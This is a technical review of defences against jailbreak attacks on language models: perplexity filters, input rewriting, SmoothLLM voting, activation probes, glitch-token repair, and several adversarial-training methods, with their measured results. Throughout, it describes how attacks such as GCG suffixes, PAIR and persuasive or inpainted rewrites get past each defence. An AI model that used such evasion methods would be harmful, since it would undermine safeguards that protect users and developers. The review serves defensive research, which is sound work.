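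The filters also rejected many harmless instructions. The simpler version rejected 6% on average, and the version that checked prompts in blocks rejected 9%, ranging from about 2% to 16% depending on the model. Jain and colleagues consider this far too many prompts to refuse, but suggest that a filter could still be useful if it passed suspicious prompts on to another defence.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

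Even a much better detector could have trouble with false alarms. Suppose one catches 99% of optimised prompts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of ordinary ones. If it checks a million prompts, of which 10 are optimised, it flags about 10 real cases and 1,000 false ones. In general, if a share $\pi$ of prompts are optimised, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, the chance that a flagged prompt is really optimised is

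$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}=\frac{0.00001\times0.99}{0.00001\times0.99+0.99999\times0.001}\approx 1\%$$

Catching the remaining 1% of attacks would hardly change this. The false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to 0.001%, for half of the flags to be real attacks. The filter that checks blocks of text would produce about 90,000 false alarms per million prompts.

In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) tested LLaMA Guard, a language model that Meta trained to recognise unsafe messages, on 17,297 prompts. They set the share of attacks at 4.2% to resemble the rate of unsafe inputs in real chat logs. Tests of detectors usually contain a much higher proportion of attacks. The first version of LLaMA Guard caught 85% of the attacks, and 77% of its flags were correct.

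Those figures imply that the detector flagged about 1.1% of the ordinary prompts. With 10 attacks per million prompts, it would raise about 8 or 9 correct flags and 11,000 false ones. Both attack rates are assumptions, and the true rate probably varies a lot between services and users. Someone testing a stolen suffix on many requests will trigger many flags from one account, which is much stronger evidence than a single flag.

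### Rewriting the prompt

Altering every prompt avoids the need to decide which ones are attacks. Jain and colleagues tried this in two ways. In one, GPT-3.5 paraphrased each prompt before the chat model received it. In the other, called retokenising, the text stayed the same but a program randomly split some of its tokens into smaller ones, such as "studying" into "study" and "ing". The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

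| Model | No suffix | Suffix | Suffix, paraphrased | Suffix, retokenised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% | 5% | 52% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 33% | 52% |
| Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 88% | not tested |
| Falcon-7B | 78% | 70% | not tested | 78% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. Alpaca complied with nearly every harmful request even without the suffix, so a defence had few refusals to restore. Its compliance rate fell slightly because GPT-3.5 sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request.

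Paraphrasing lowered the quality of replies to ordinary instructions by roughly 10% to 15%. Part of this drop may have occurred because GPT-3.5, which did the paraphrasing, occasionally answered an instruction instead of rephrasing it. A better paraphraser might do less damage, but any paraphrase risks losing details in prompts where the exact wording matters, such as code.

Retokenising was much less effective, and it also reduced quality. Altering every input can also weaken a model's safety training. On Vicuna, retokenising raised the success rate of harmful requests with no suffix from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues infer that the models had learned to refuse normally tokenised requests and were worse at refusing the same words split into smaller pieces.

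### Voting over edited copies

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, built a defence on the fragility of optimised inputs. Their program makes several copies of a prompt and changes a few random characters in each. It runs the model on every copy and uses a judge program to decide whether each reply is harmful. If most replies are harmless, the program returns one of those. Otherwise, it returns a harmful one.

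Suppose an edited copy of an attack still works with probability $p$, independently of the other copies. With an odd number $N$ of copies, the chance that most of them work is

$$\sum_{t=(N+1)/2}^{N}\binom{N}{t}p^t(1-p)^{N-t}$$

For five copies and $p=0.2$, this gives

$$10(0.2)^3(0.8)^2+5(0.2)^4(0.8)+(0.2)^5\approx 0.058$$

So an attack that survives editing 20% of the time succeeds against the vote only about 6% of the time. But if it survives 90% of the time, it succeeds against the vote 99% of the time, so voting makes the attack slightly more reliable than a single edited copy would. The defence therefore depends on editing usually breaking the attack.

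The probability $p$ also has to describe the particular input, not an average over many inputs. If one attack in five survives every edit and the other four never survive, edited copies work 20% of the time on average. Voting would still let 20% of the attacks through, not 6%. Cherepanova and Zou found that removing one token broke most of their prompts, but an average like this can't show how much voting would help.

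The attacks that Robey and colleagues tested were mostly fragile. Without a defence, GCG suffixes succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and about half the time on Llama 2. When the defence replaced random characters in more than six copies of the prompt, the suffixes succeeded less than 1% of the time on both models. With only two copies and 10% of the characters edited, the rates fell to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2.

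Voting worked less well against a readable attack. It cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29, but only halved it on Vicuna and GPT-4. The weaker effect is roughly what one would expect, because a few typing errors rarely stop a model from understanding an English sentence.

Robey and colleagues also derive a guarantee by assuming that a suffix fails whenever at least $k$ of its characters change. Their average Llama 2 attack had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Editing 10% of the prompt changes 16 characters, about 9 of them in the suffix, so the attack would fail on nearly every copy if $k$ were 5. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes the assumption by allowing the attack to succeed on a small share of heavily edited copies. Both guarantees hold only if the attack is fragile, which the defender can't ensure.

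### What voting costs

The edits also make the models less accurate on ordinary questions. With 20 copies and 5% of characters edited, Vicuna's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 77.4% to 71.9%, and Llama 2's fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

Robey and colleagues propose a fix: have the model answer the original, unedited prompt whenever the vote finds no attack. They report that this restored ordinary performance with similar protection. But as they describe it, the fix shouldn't protect against attacks that the edits break, because the vote would find no attack and the model would answer the original prompt with the attack intact. Either the description is wrong or the reported protection has another explanation.

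They argue that the attacker does most of the computation, since GCG makes about 256,000 queries to find one suffix and the defence makes at most 20 per prompt. But the defence has to run on every prompt, not only on attacks. With ten copies and one attack per 100,000 prompts, it makes 900,000 extra queries for each attack. An attacker who finds a suffix that works on many requests also only has to run the search once. Voting looks more practical as a second check on prompts flagged by a detector that uses less compute.

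### When the attacker knows the defence

A more basic problem with all of these defences is that an attacker who knows which regularity a defence relies on can search for inputs without it, including readable ones. High perplexity is especially easy to avoid in principle, because a harmful request doesn't need gibberish around it.

Evaluations against attackers who adapt to the defence have given mixed results. Jain and colleagues and Robey and colleagues found that early searches struggled against perplexity filters and voting, but Alshaalan and Rodrigues report that inputs aimed at LLaMA Guard lowered its detection rate. A failed adaptive attack is weak evidence that a defence works, just as a failed search doesn't prove that an output is unreachable. Jain and colleagues say their favourable results might not last if search algorithms improve.

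Alshaalan and Rodrigues later collected 1,012 attacks from five search methods, three of which were designed to keep the suffix fluent. They matched these with 1,012 ordinary prompts that had the same spread of perplexities as the attacks from those three methods. On all six models they tested, overall perplexity was no better than chance at distinguishing the attacks from the ordinary prompts.

The matching guaranteed this result, so it doesn't show how well a perplexity filter would work on normal traffic. It does show that fluent attacks overlap in perplexity with real prompts, in this case questions in many languages and varied instructions. A filter strict enough to stop those attacks would also block many of these prompts.

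Checking perplexity in short blocks worked somewhat better. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, was between 0.74 and 0.83 at the best block length for each model. Flagging every prompt in this test would score 0.67, so the lowest scores are not impressive.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues's own detector looks for a lasting change partway through the prompt. At each token, it measures the model's uncertainty about what comes next, and compares this with the typical uncertainty over the developer's fixed instructions, which come before the user's message. If $Z_t$ is the standardised difference at token $t$, the detector keeps a running total

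$$W_t=\max(0,\;W_{t-1}+Z_t)$$

and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. One surprising word has little lasting effect because the total falls again over the ordinary words that follow. A suffix that keeps the model slightly more uncertain than usual pushes the total steadily upwards.

This detector scored between 0.77 and 0.85, better than the block method on five models and about the same on the sixth. On Llama-2-7B, 20% of its flags were wrong. That error rate and its F1 score imply that it flagged about one in five of the ordinary prompts. Those prompts were deliberately difficult, but the detector is still not accurate enough to refuse prompts by itself.

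Keeping a running total of each token's improbability worked even better on Llama-2-7B, with an F1 of 0.87 compared with 0.82 for uncertainty. So the fluent suffixes in this test were still slightly unnatural, but a simple average missed the signal because it was spread over many tokens. An attacker could presumably search for suffixes that avoid this signal too, a risk Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge.

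### Looking for harm instead of strangeness

A detector can also read the model's activations. Melamed and colleagues' probes distinguished optimised prompts from natural ones with high accuracy, but we can't tell whether they would be usable without a measured false-alarm rate on real traffic. Ben-Tov and colleagues' attention defence avoids this problem by treating every prompt the same way.

Developers have used similar probes to look for dangerous content, whether or not the prompt is strange. The most detailed figures are from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system checks both the user's prompt and the reply as the model writes it.

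A probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations scores every exchange. This adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. If the score is high enough, a separate language model trained as a classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block it. On a collection of past attacks, the mistakes of the probe and the classifier were more independent than those of two such classifiers, which is why combining them helped.

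Cunningham and colleagues compare this system with three earlier designs. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability here if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions, with each of those answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Computing cost, compared with the oldest design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real queries refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
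| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in cost. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new system's 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for the original, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports as the increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations. But their own figure for the older design is 0.073%, so much of the apparent drop must come from something other than the latest changes. The new system also refuses slightly more queries than the two designs before it.

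The attack results are good, but they don't show that the newest system is more robust than the previous one. At the previous system's rate, we would expect about 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could easily be luck. In an estimated 1,736 hours, no tester found an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Testers in the main programme hadn't managed this against the previous system either, but experts outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

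The two stages deal sensibly with the base-rate problem. In a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of queries to the second stage. Refusing all of those would have made the product unusable, but an unnecessary second check only uses some extra computing. The whole system refused about 0.05% of queries. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the false-alarm rate should be a little lower.

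This approach is also harder to evade than a filter for strange text, because an attacker who avoids gibberish still needs the dangerous content itself. They can only try to disguise it, and the earlier designs show that this sometimes works. But the approach protects only against the kinds of harm its developers trained it to recognise, so it would miss a nonsense prompt that made the model insult somebody or state a falsehood. The published results also don't show how well it handles optimised nonsense in particular, since the testers could use any kind of attack.

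### Repairing a known cause

When researchers know why an input causes odd behaviour, they may be able to fix the cause. Glitch tokens are entries in a model's vocabulary that produce strange results because the model has learned them badly. One model treats the single token "fortawesome" as the name of a game about building forts, but correctly describes an icon library when a space splits the name into "fort awesome".

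Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, repair glitch tokens without changing the model. They tested whether each of ten open models could repeat every token in its vocabulary, spell it and count its characters. They classed a token as a glitch if the model failed any of these tests. This broad definition covered 12% to 20% of each vocabulary, including many tokens on which the model failed only the counting test.

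They first tried a blanket repair on two models, deleting the rules that build glitch tokens out of smaller pieces. This fixed 37% and 41% of the glitch tokens but broke 10% and 6% of the normal ones, leaving both models with more faulty tokens than before. For example, the normal token "Infrastructure" is built from the glitch token "rastructure", so removing the glitch token also broke the normal one. Jain and colleagues' random retokenising was similarly indiscriminate, which may partly explain why it reduced the quality of ordinary replies.

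GlitchPatch instead finds a separate replacement for each glitch token. It lists the ways of writing the same characters with normal tokens, tries the most promising on a set of test prompts, and saves the best one if it also passes a further check. When a user's text contains a glitch token with a saved replacement, GlitchPatch substitutes it and leaves the rest of the text unchanged.

The repair fixed 85.1% of the glitch tokens on average, compared with 70.7% for the best earlier method, which requires access to the model's internals. It broke no normal tokens, because the program is designed to leave them alone. On more realistic tasks, such as copying text that contains glitch tokens or answering questions about them, average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%. When Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into harmful requests, the repair reduced the share of unsafe replies from 23.4%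 to 6.1%.

The repair couldn't fix about 5% of the glitch tokens in one model, Qwen3.8-27B, because they had no alternative spelling. Developers also have to rebuild the list whenever they change the model's weights or vocabulary, which took up to about two hours on eight processors.

The main experiments don't test GCG prompts. Melamed and colleagues suggested that optimised prompts contain many rare tokens because models have learned those tokens poorly. Researchers could check this by applying GlitchPatch to working GCG prompts and seeing whether it breaks more of them than splitting the same number of normal tokens does. If it did, poorly learned tokens would probably explain part of how those prompts work.

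Even then, an attacker could search again with the repair in place. Tang and colleagues could find the faulty tokens because even the largest vocabulary they studied has only about 262,000 entries, few enough to test one by one. Vicuna's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ different 20-token prompts, too many to compile a similar list of those that cause misbehaviour.

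## Adversarial training tests: how far robustness extends beyond the inputs trained on

In adversarial training, a developer searches for prompts that cause misbehaviour and trains the model to respond safely to them. The search can't find every such prompt, so the training stops a determined attacker only if the model also learns to resist prompts the search missed.

The usual objective combines the attacker's problem with the developer's:

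$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\hat{x}\in\mathcal{N}(x)}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\hat{x}),y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is the correct response, and $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the model responds badly. $\mathcal{N}(x)$ is the set of altered versions of $x$ that the attacker may use. The inner maximisation finds the altered version on which the model does worst, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss, averaged over the training set. Training alternates between the two steps because each update to the model can change which input is worst.

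With a language model there is no single correct response to a harmful request, so developers usually minimise an average of three terms:

$$\log P_\theta(y_{\text{harmful}}\mid\hat{x})\;-\;\log P_\theta(y_{\text{safe}}\mid\hat{x})\;-\;\log P_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

The first term makes a harmful reply less likely and the second makes a refusal more likely. The third rewards good answers $y_u$ to ordinary requests $x_u$. Without this third term, a model could do well on the objective by refusing every request.

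Adversarial training on text uses a search to approximate the inner maximum, the highest loss that any allowed input can cause, because nobody can compute it. The search usually finds inputs that cause a lower loss than the true worst case, so a low training loss can mean either that the model is robust or that the search was weak.

### How few prompts a search tries

A 32,000-token vocabulary allows roughly $10^{90}$ 20-token prompts. A GCG search with 256 candidates at each of 1,000 steps tries 256,000 of them. Even a million such searches would leave more than $10^{78}$ prompts untried for each one tried.

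These guided tries find far more than random ones would. But each search follows one path from its starting point, and training uses only a few prompts from that path, so nearly all of the protection has to come from generalisation.

### An early test with human attackers

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) measured how much harder it is to find new failures after adversarial training. The system was meant to continue short story excerpts without any character being injured. One model wrote candidate sentences, and a classifier rejected those it judged to describe an injury. A failure occurred when the classifier accepted a sentence in which a character was injured.

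They trained the classifier on 1,492 examples from contractors who were trying to fool it, then added 12,514 machine paraphrases and 4,904 examples that contractors wrote with a special tool. The tool highlighted the tokens with the largest gradients and suggested plausible replacements that would lower the injury score. Contractors using it were in effect doing gradient-guided token search by hand, restricted to readable text. The table shows the average time contractors needed to find a failure, with 95% confidence intervals.

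| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time attackers needed to fool the classifier, whether or not they had the tool. The attackers were contractors writing new examples, so the classifier had generalised to some extent. But the extra time wouldn't deter anyone willing to spend half an hour. Examples that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier versions nearly as often, so most exploited old weaknesses that three rounds of training had missed.

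The failures that contractors found after training were milder. The worst in a sample of ten only implied that a character's father had died. But when Ziegler and colleagues attacked the classifier with the same tool, they found failures that included direct injuries, partly because they used different strategies. So the contractors' difficulty in finding serious failures was weak evidence that few existed.

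Testing on ordinary stories would not have shown the improvement. Both before and after adversarial training, the classifier let through only two or three of 2,447 injurious sentences in a random sample, partly by rejecting about a quarter of the harmless ones.

### Searching prompts, embeddings or activations

Later work on language models replaced the contractors with automatic searches, which differ mainly in what they are allowed to change.

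Discrete adversarial training searches for prompts that an attacker could type and trains the model on them. The best-known version, R2D2, uses GCG suffixes and keeps updating them as the model changes. Finding these prompts takes over 100 GPU-hours for a model with 7 billion parameters, according to *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025).

Embedding-space training, also called continuous adversarial training (CAT), slightly shifts the vectors that represent a harmful request's tokens in whatever direction makes a harmful reply most likely. This is fast because it can follow the gradient directly, as with images, instead of searching for tokens.

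Latent adversarial training makes similar shifts deeper in the model. If $f_\theta$ stands for the earlier layers and $g_\theta$ for the later ones, the search looks for the shift

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y_{\text{harmful}}\big)$$

and training then makes the model refuse despite the shift. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, applied shifts at four layers. They hoped that activations represent concepts more abstractly than tokens do, so that one shift could stand in for many different prompts.

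They also measured compute by counting passes through the model. R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many passes as plain refusal training, which uses unaltered harmful requests. Embedding-space training needed 9 times as many as plain refusal training, with or without latent shifts. The gap between R2D2 and the combined method was smaller in GPU-hours, at about 36-fold.

Plain refusal training achieved much of the improvement against GCG on Llama-3-8B, cutting the attack's success rate from 19.7% to 3.9%. The combined method cut it to 0.9%. The extra training mattered more against PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request in readable English. PAIR succeeded 8.9% of the time on the original model, 14.3% after refusal training and 3.3% after the combined method.

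### What it means to train on inputs nobody can type

Tokens are isolated points in the embedding space, and most shifted vectors lie between them and match no text. If a model resists every shift up to size $\epsilon$, it also resists any real prompt whose vectors lie within that distance. But a GCG suffix adds 20 tokens to the request, and a paraphrase may replace nearly all of the request's tokens, so neither is a small shift of the original. When embedding-space training protects against GCG suffixes, robustness has therefore generalised beyond the shifts used in training.

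Some of the training also covers inputs that no chatbot user could send, which may make a model refuse more than it needs to. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* proves that unrestricted vectors can in principle make a model produce any sentence, so covering the whole embedding space isn't a realistic goal.

MixAT combines discrete prompts with embedding shifts. It starts from persuasive rewrites of a harmful request, written $\mathcal{R}(x)$, and applies the shifts to those:

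$$\mathcal{N}(x)=\{x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\}$$

The table shows attack success rates on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. "Any attack" is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of seven kinds of attack worked. The last column shows how often the model answered requests from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. All figures are percentages.

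| Trained on | GCG suffixes | Persuasive rewrites | Human-written attacks | Any attack | XSTest answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adversarial training | 85.0 | 87.5 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 |
| GCG suffixes (R2D2) | 0 | 65.0 | 45.0 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| Persuasive rewrites | 55.0 | 2.5 | 57.5 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| Embedding shifts (CAT) | 5.0 | 40.0 | 5.0 | 70.0 | 50.8 |
| Shifted rewrites (MixAT) | 12.5 | 0 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
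| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

Training on GCG suffixes stopped GCG, but persuasive rewrites still worked 65% of the time. Training on the rewrites stopped them but not GCG. Both models were equally vulnerable to an attacker who could try every attack, so a developer who tested either model only against the attack it was trained on would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

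MixAT trains on rewrites and embedding shifts, which seem to protect against different attacks. Training on rewrites alone left GCG with a 55% success rate, so most of MixAT's protection against suffixes must come from the embedding shifts. Adding GCG suffixes to the training cut the worst-case attack success rate from 15% to 7.5%, but took about eight times as much computation and reduced the share of XSTest requests the model answered. The test set apparently had only 40 requests, so the improvement amounts to three of them.

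The comparison with latent training is less informative. Dékány and colleagues trained two latent versions of Zephyr, but attacks on one still succeeded for nearly every request, and the other scored 22.9% on the MMLU exam, no better than guessing. A latent-trained version of Llama 3 that its developers had released did better, with a worst-case figure of 40%, although the abstract gives figures above 50% for earlier defences.

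### Short suffixes and long ones

Searching for longer suffixes takes more memory and time, so developers would like to train on short ones. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that this is often enough. If training uses $M_{\text{train}}$ adversarial positions and the attack uses $M_{\text{test}}$, their bound on the error is

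$$O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right)+O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of ordinary examples in the prompt and $d$ is the number of values in each example. If an attack becomes four times as long, doubling the training length leaves the last term unchanged. Training on lengths proportional to $\sqrt{M}$ is therefore enough to keep the bound from growing with attacks of length $M$.

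The theorem is about a much simpler model than a chatbot, with a single attention layer and without the step that turns attention scores into weights adding up to 1. The model must infer a linear rule from numerical examples in its prompt and apply that rule to a new example. The attacker adds further examples and can shift each by a limited amount. The proof assumes that the adversarial part of the prompt isn't too long compared with the rest, and that training continues indefinitely and minimises a simpler upper bound on the true loss.

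The bound is also loose. Its full version contains a fixed term of $2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$, where $\Lambda$ is the covariance matrix of the examples. A model that ignored its prompt and always answered zero would have an error of only $\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$, a quarter of that term. The theorem shows how the guarantee changes with length, but not that the trained model is better than one that ignores its prompt.

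The experiments are more persuasive. Fu and colleagues trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes cut the attack success rate by at least 30% at every attack length. This training took 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

For GCG, the correlation between success rate and $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ was above 0.7 on every model. Any formula that rises with attack length and falls with training length would probably correlate well too, so this result is stronger evidence for those two trends than for the square root.

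Results for other attacks were mixed. Training Vicuna-7B on 20-token suffixes cut the success rate of DeepInception, a readable attack, from 76% to zero. The rate for PAIR, which rewrites requests, fell only from 84% to 42%. Training on 50-token suffixes evidently didn't help further, as PAIR still succeeded 55% of the time.

### Extending the theory to embeddings

In April 2026, Fu and Wang, in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, used similar theory to ask why shifting embeddings protects against attacks made of tokens. They added a trainable embedding matrix to the simplified model and proved a bound of the form

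$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

Here $M$ is the number of examples the attacker alters, and $\rho$ is how far it can move each one. The $\sigma_i$ are the embedding matrix's singular values, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and $\epsilon$ is the size of the shifts in training. The bound falls as $\epsilon$ grows, so in this model larger shifts in the embedding space give a better guarantee against changes to the original input.

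Their formula for the trained model's predictions suggests that this protection has a drawback. If the embedding matrix stays fixed while $\epsilon$ grows, the predictions shrink towards zero. The model becomes harder to mislead because its examples affect its predictions less, whether or not an attacker has altered them.

Fu and Wang also proposed ER-CAT, an improved version of CAT that penalises differences between the singular values. The table shows GCG success rates and, as a measure of usefulness, how often a judge preferred the model's replies to those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Each cell gives the percentages for the original model, CAT and ER-CAT.

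| Model | GCG success | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 → 12.6 / 16.4 | 76.9 → 36.7 / 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 → 7.4 / 7.6 | 91.0 → 15.8 / 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 → 23.6 / 15.6 | 86.7 → 67.5 / 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 → 3.4 / 2.4 | 86.0 → 45.7 / 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 → 20.6 / 16.8 | 91.1 → 77.1 / 74.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8 → 18.0 / 16.0 | 64.0 → 41.8 / 40.4 |

Both methods made every model harder to attack but less useful. Mistral lost most of its usefulness, even though the training included ordinary requests. The advantage is speed. CAT took 13 to 17 minutes on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. Assuming similar hardware, that is about a fiftieth of the time discrete training on 20-token suffixes took.

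The case for ER-CAT is weaker than it looks from the table. ER-CAT gave the adversarial part of the loss a weight of 0.1, while CAT gave it 0.5, and this alone could explain why Vicuna stayed more useful under ER-CAT. Changing the strength of the new penalty made little difference. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same weight.

### The gap between training attacks and other prompts

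All of these methods start from a fixed list of harmful requests. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, February 2026) argues that this is the methods' main weakness. A model may refuse an optimised attack but comply with the same request written in the past tense or another language.

They distinguish two averages. If $\ell(x,y;\theta)$ is the worst loss near a given example, the population risk averages it over the true distribution of language $q$, and the empirical risk averages it over the training set:

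$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\,[\ell(x,y;\theta)],\qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{emp}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\ell(x,y;\theta)]$$

A stronger search improves the estimate of $\ell$ for each example, but does nothing about prompts that are unlike anything in $\mathcal{D}$.

Hu and colleagues found such prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. They gave it a harmful reply and had it fill in a prompt that might have come before, a process called inpainting. They generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful requests, kept the 16 per request that worked best on the model they were protecting, and applied embedding-space training to those 1,600 prompts. They call the method DAT.

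The table shows results for Llama-3-8B, in percentages. Best-of-N tries many random variations of a request. The row "inpainted prompts only" leaves out the embedding shifts.

| Training | GCG | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
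| Inpainted prompts only | 20 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

MixAT's row shows how much a worst-case score depends on which attacks are included. The four attacks other than inpainting together broke it on at most 10% of requests. Adding inpainting raised the worst-case score to 77%.

DAT did much better on Llama, and on Qwen2.5-14B it cut the worst-case figure from 100% to 18%. Scores on the MMLU exam barely changed, but Qwen answered only 46.4% of the XSTest requests, down from 74.8%. A developer who measured usefulness only by exam questions would miss this loss.

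It isn't clear that DAT closed the distribution gap. DAT trains models on inpainted prompts, and inpainting was also the attack on which it outperformed rival methods. The test used different harmful requests, so the model hadn't simply memorised the answers, but it had trained on the same kind of attack. R2D2, which was trained against GCG, looked just as good when tested with GCG. The main results don't include past-tense or translated requests, which Hu and colleagues use to introduce the problem.

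They also prove that training on a good imitation of $q$ keeps the measured risk close to the population risk. The theorem assumes that the training prompts follow the diffusion model's distribution. In the experiments, however, they kept only the most effective 1.6% of its output.

### Giving the hardest cases more weight

Another approach is to get more out of the attacks already found. In May 2026, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, introduced WARDEN, which gives more weight to the training examples on which the model does worst. It replaces the average loss with

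$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\epsilon+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\lambda+\kappa}\Big)\Big]\Big\}$$

where $\epsilon$ limits how far the weights can move from equal, $\kappa$ is a small constant for stability, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reweighting. The effect is to weight each example in proportion to $\exp(\mathcal{L}/(\lambda+\kappa))$. Suppose two examples have losses of 1 and 3. If $\lambda+\kappa=10$, the harder one gets 55% of the weight, and if $\lambda+\kappa=1$, it gets 88%.

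WARDEN is added to an existing method, and Zhang and colleagues tried it with CAT, MixAT and CAPO, another form of embedding-space training. It either learns $\lambda$ gradually during training or solves for it at each step. The table shows the average success rate across four kinds of attack, and the share of 40 simple harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model and base method | Attack success without adversarial training | Base method → with WARDEN | Harmless requests answered |
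| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO (solved) | 85.0% | 44.1% → 20.6% | 97.5% → 95% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO (solved) | 85.6% | 22.6% → 12.1% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, MixAT (learned) | 85.6% | 1.3% → 0% | 97.5% → 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT (learned) | 5.0% | 6.3% → 0% | 100% → 65% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT (solved) | 5.0% | 6.3% → 4.5% | 100% → 100% |

The Mistral result is the best evidence for the method, because attack success fell by half with little loss of usefulness. On Zephyr with CAPO, attack success also fell by almost half, but the model stopped answering half of the harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues describe the drop to 65% on Llama 3 as the main exception to their favourable results, although Zephyr's drop was larger. Llama 3 already resisted these attacks well before this training, so its scores are weak evidence of how well the method protects a vulnerable model.

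Robustness depends heavily on the strength of the reweighting. With a fixed $\lambda$ of 5, attacks on Mistral succeeded 53.6% of the time, more often than with no reweighting. Letting the weights move too far from equal also made the model less robust, perhaps because a few extreme examples dominated training.

Reweighting can't give any weight to prompts that training never used, because their weight starts at zero and multiplying zero by any factor leaves it at zero. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee robustness to attacks very different from those it trained on.

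### Does understanding help developers choose training cases?

Hu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the choice of cases matters. They compared training on the 16 inpainted prompts per request that worked best with training on the 16 that worked worst. The model trained on the best prompts resisted 78% of inpainting attacks, compared with 39% for the model trained on the worst, at the same level of compliance with harmless requests. Training on a single effective prompt per request gave 46%, which was still better than training on the 16 worst.

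If understanding strange inputs helped a developer find cases like these, it could greatly reduce the number needed. Fu and colleagues' work on length is a modest example, because developers can save hours of training if they know that short suffixes give much of the protection. MixAT is another. Its developers knew that embedding-space training handled rewrites less well than suffixes, so they centred the shifts on rewrites. Ziegler and colleagues' tool also helped people find failures about 35% to 40% faster by showing which tokens mattered.

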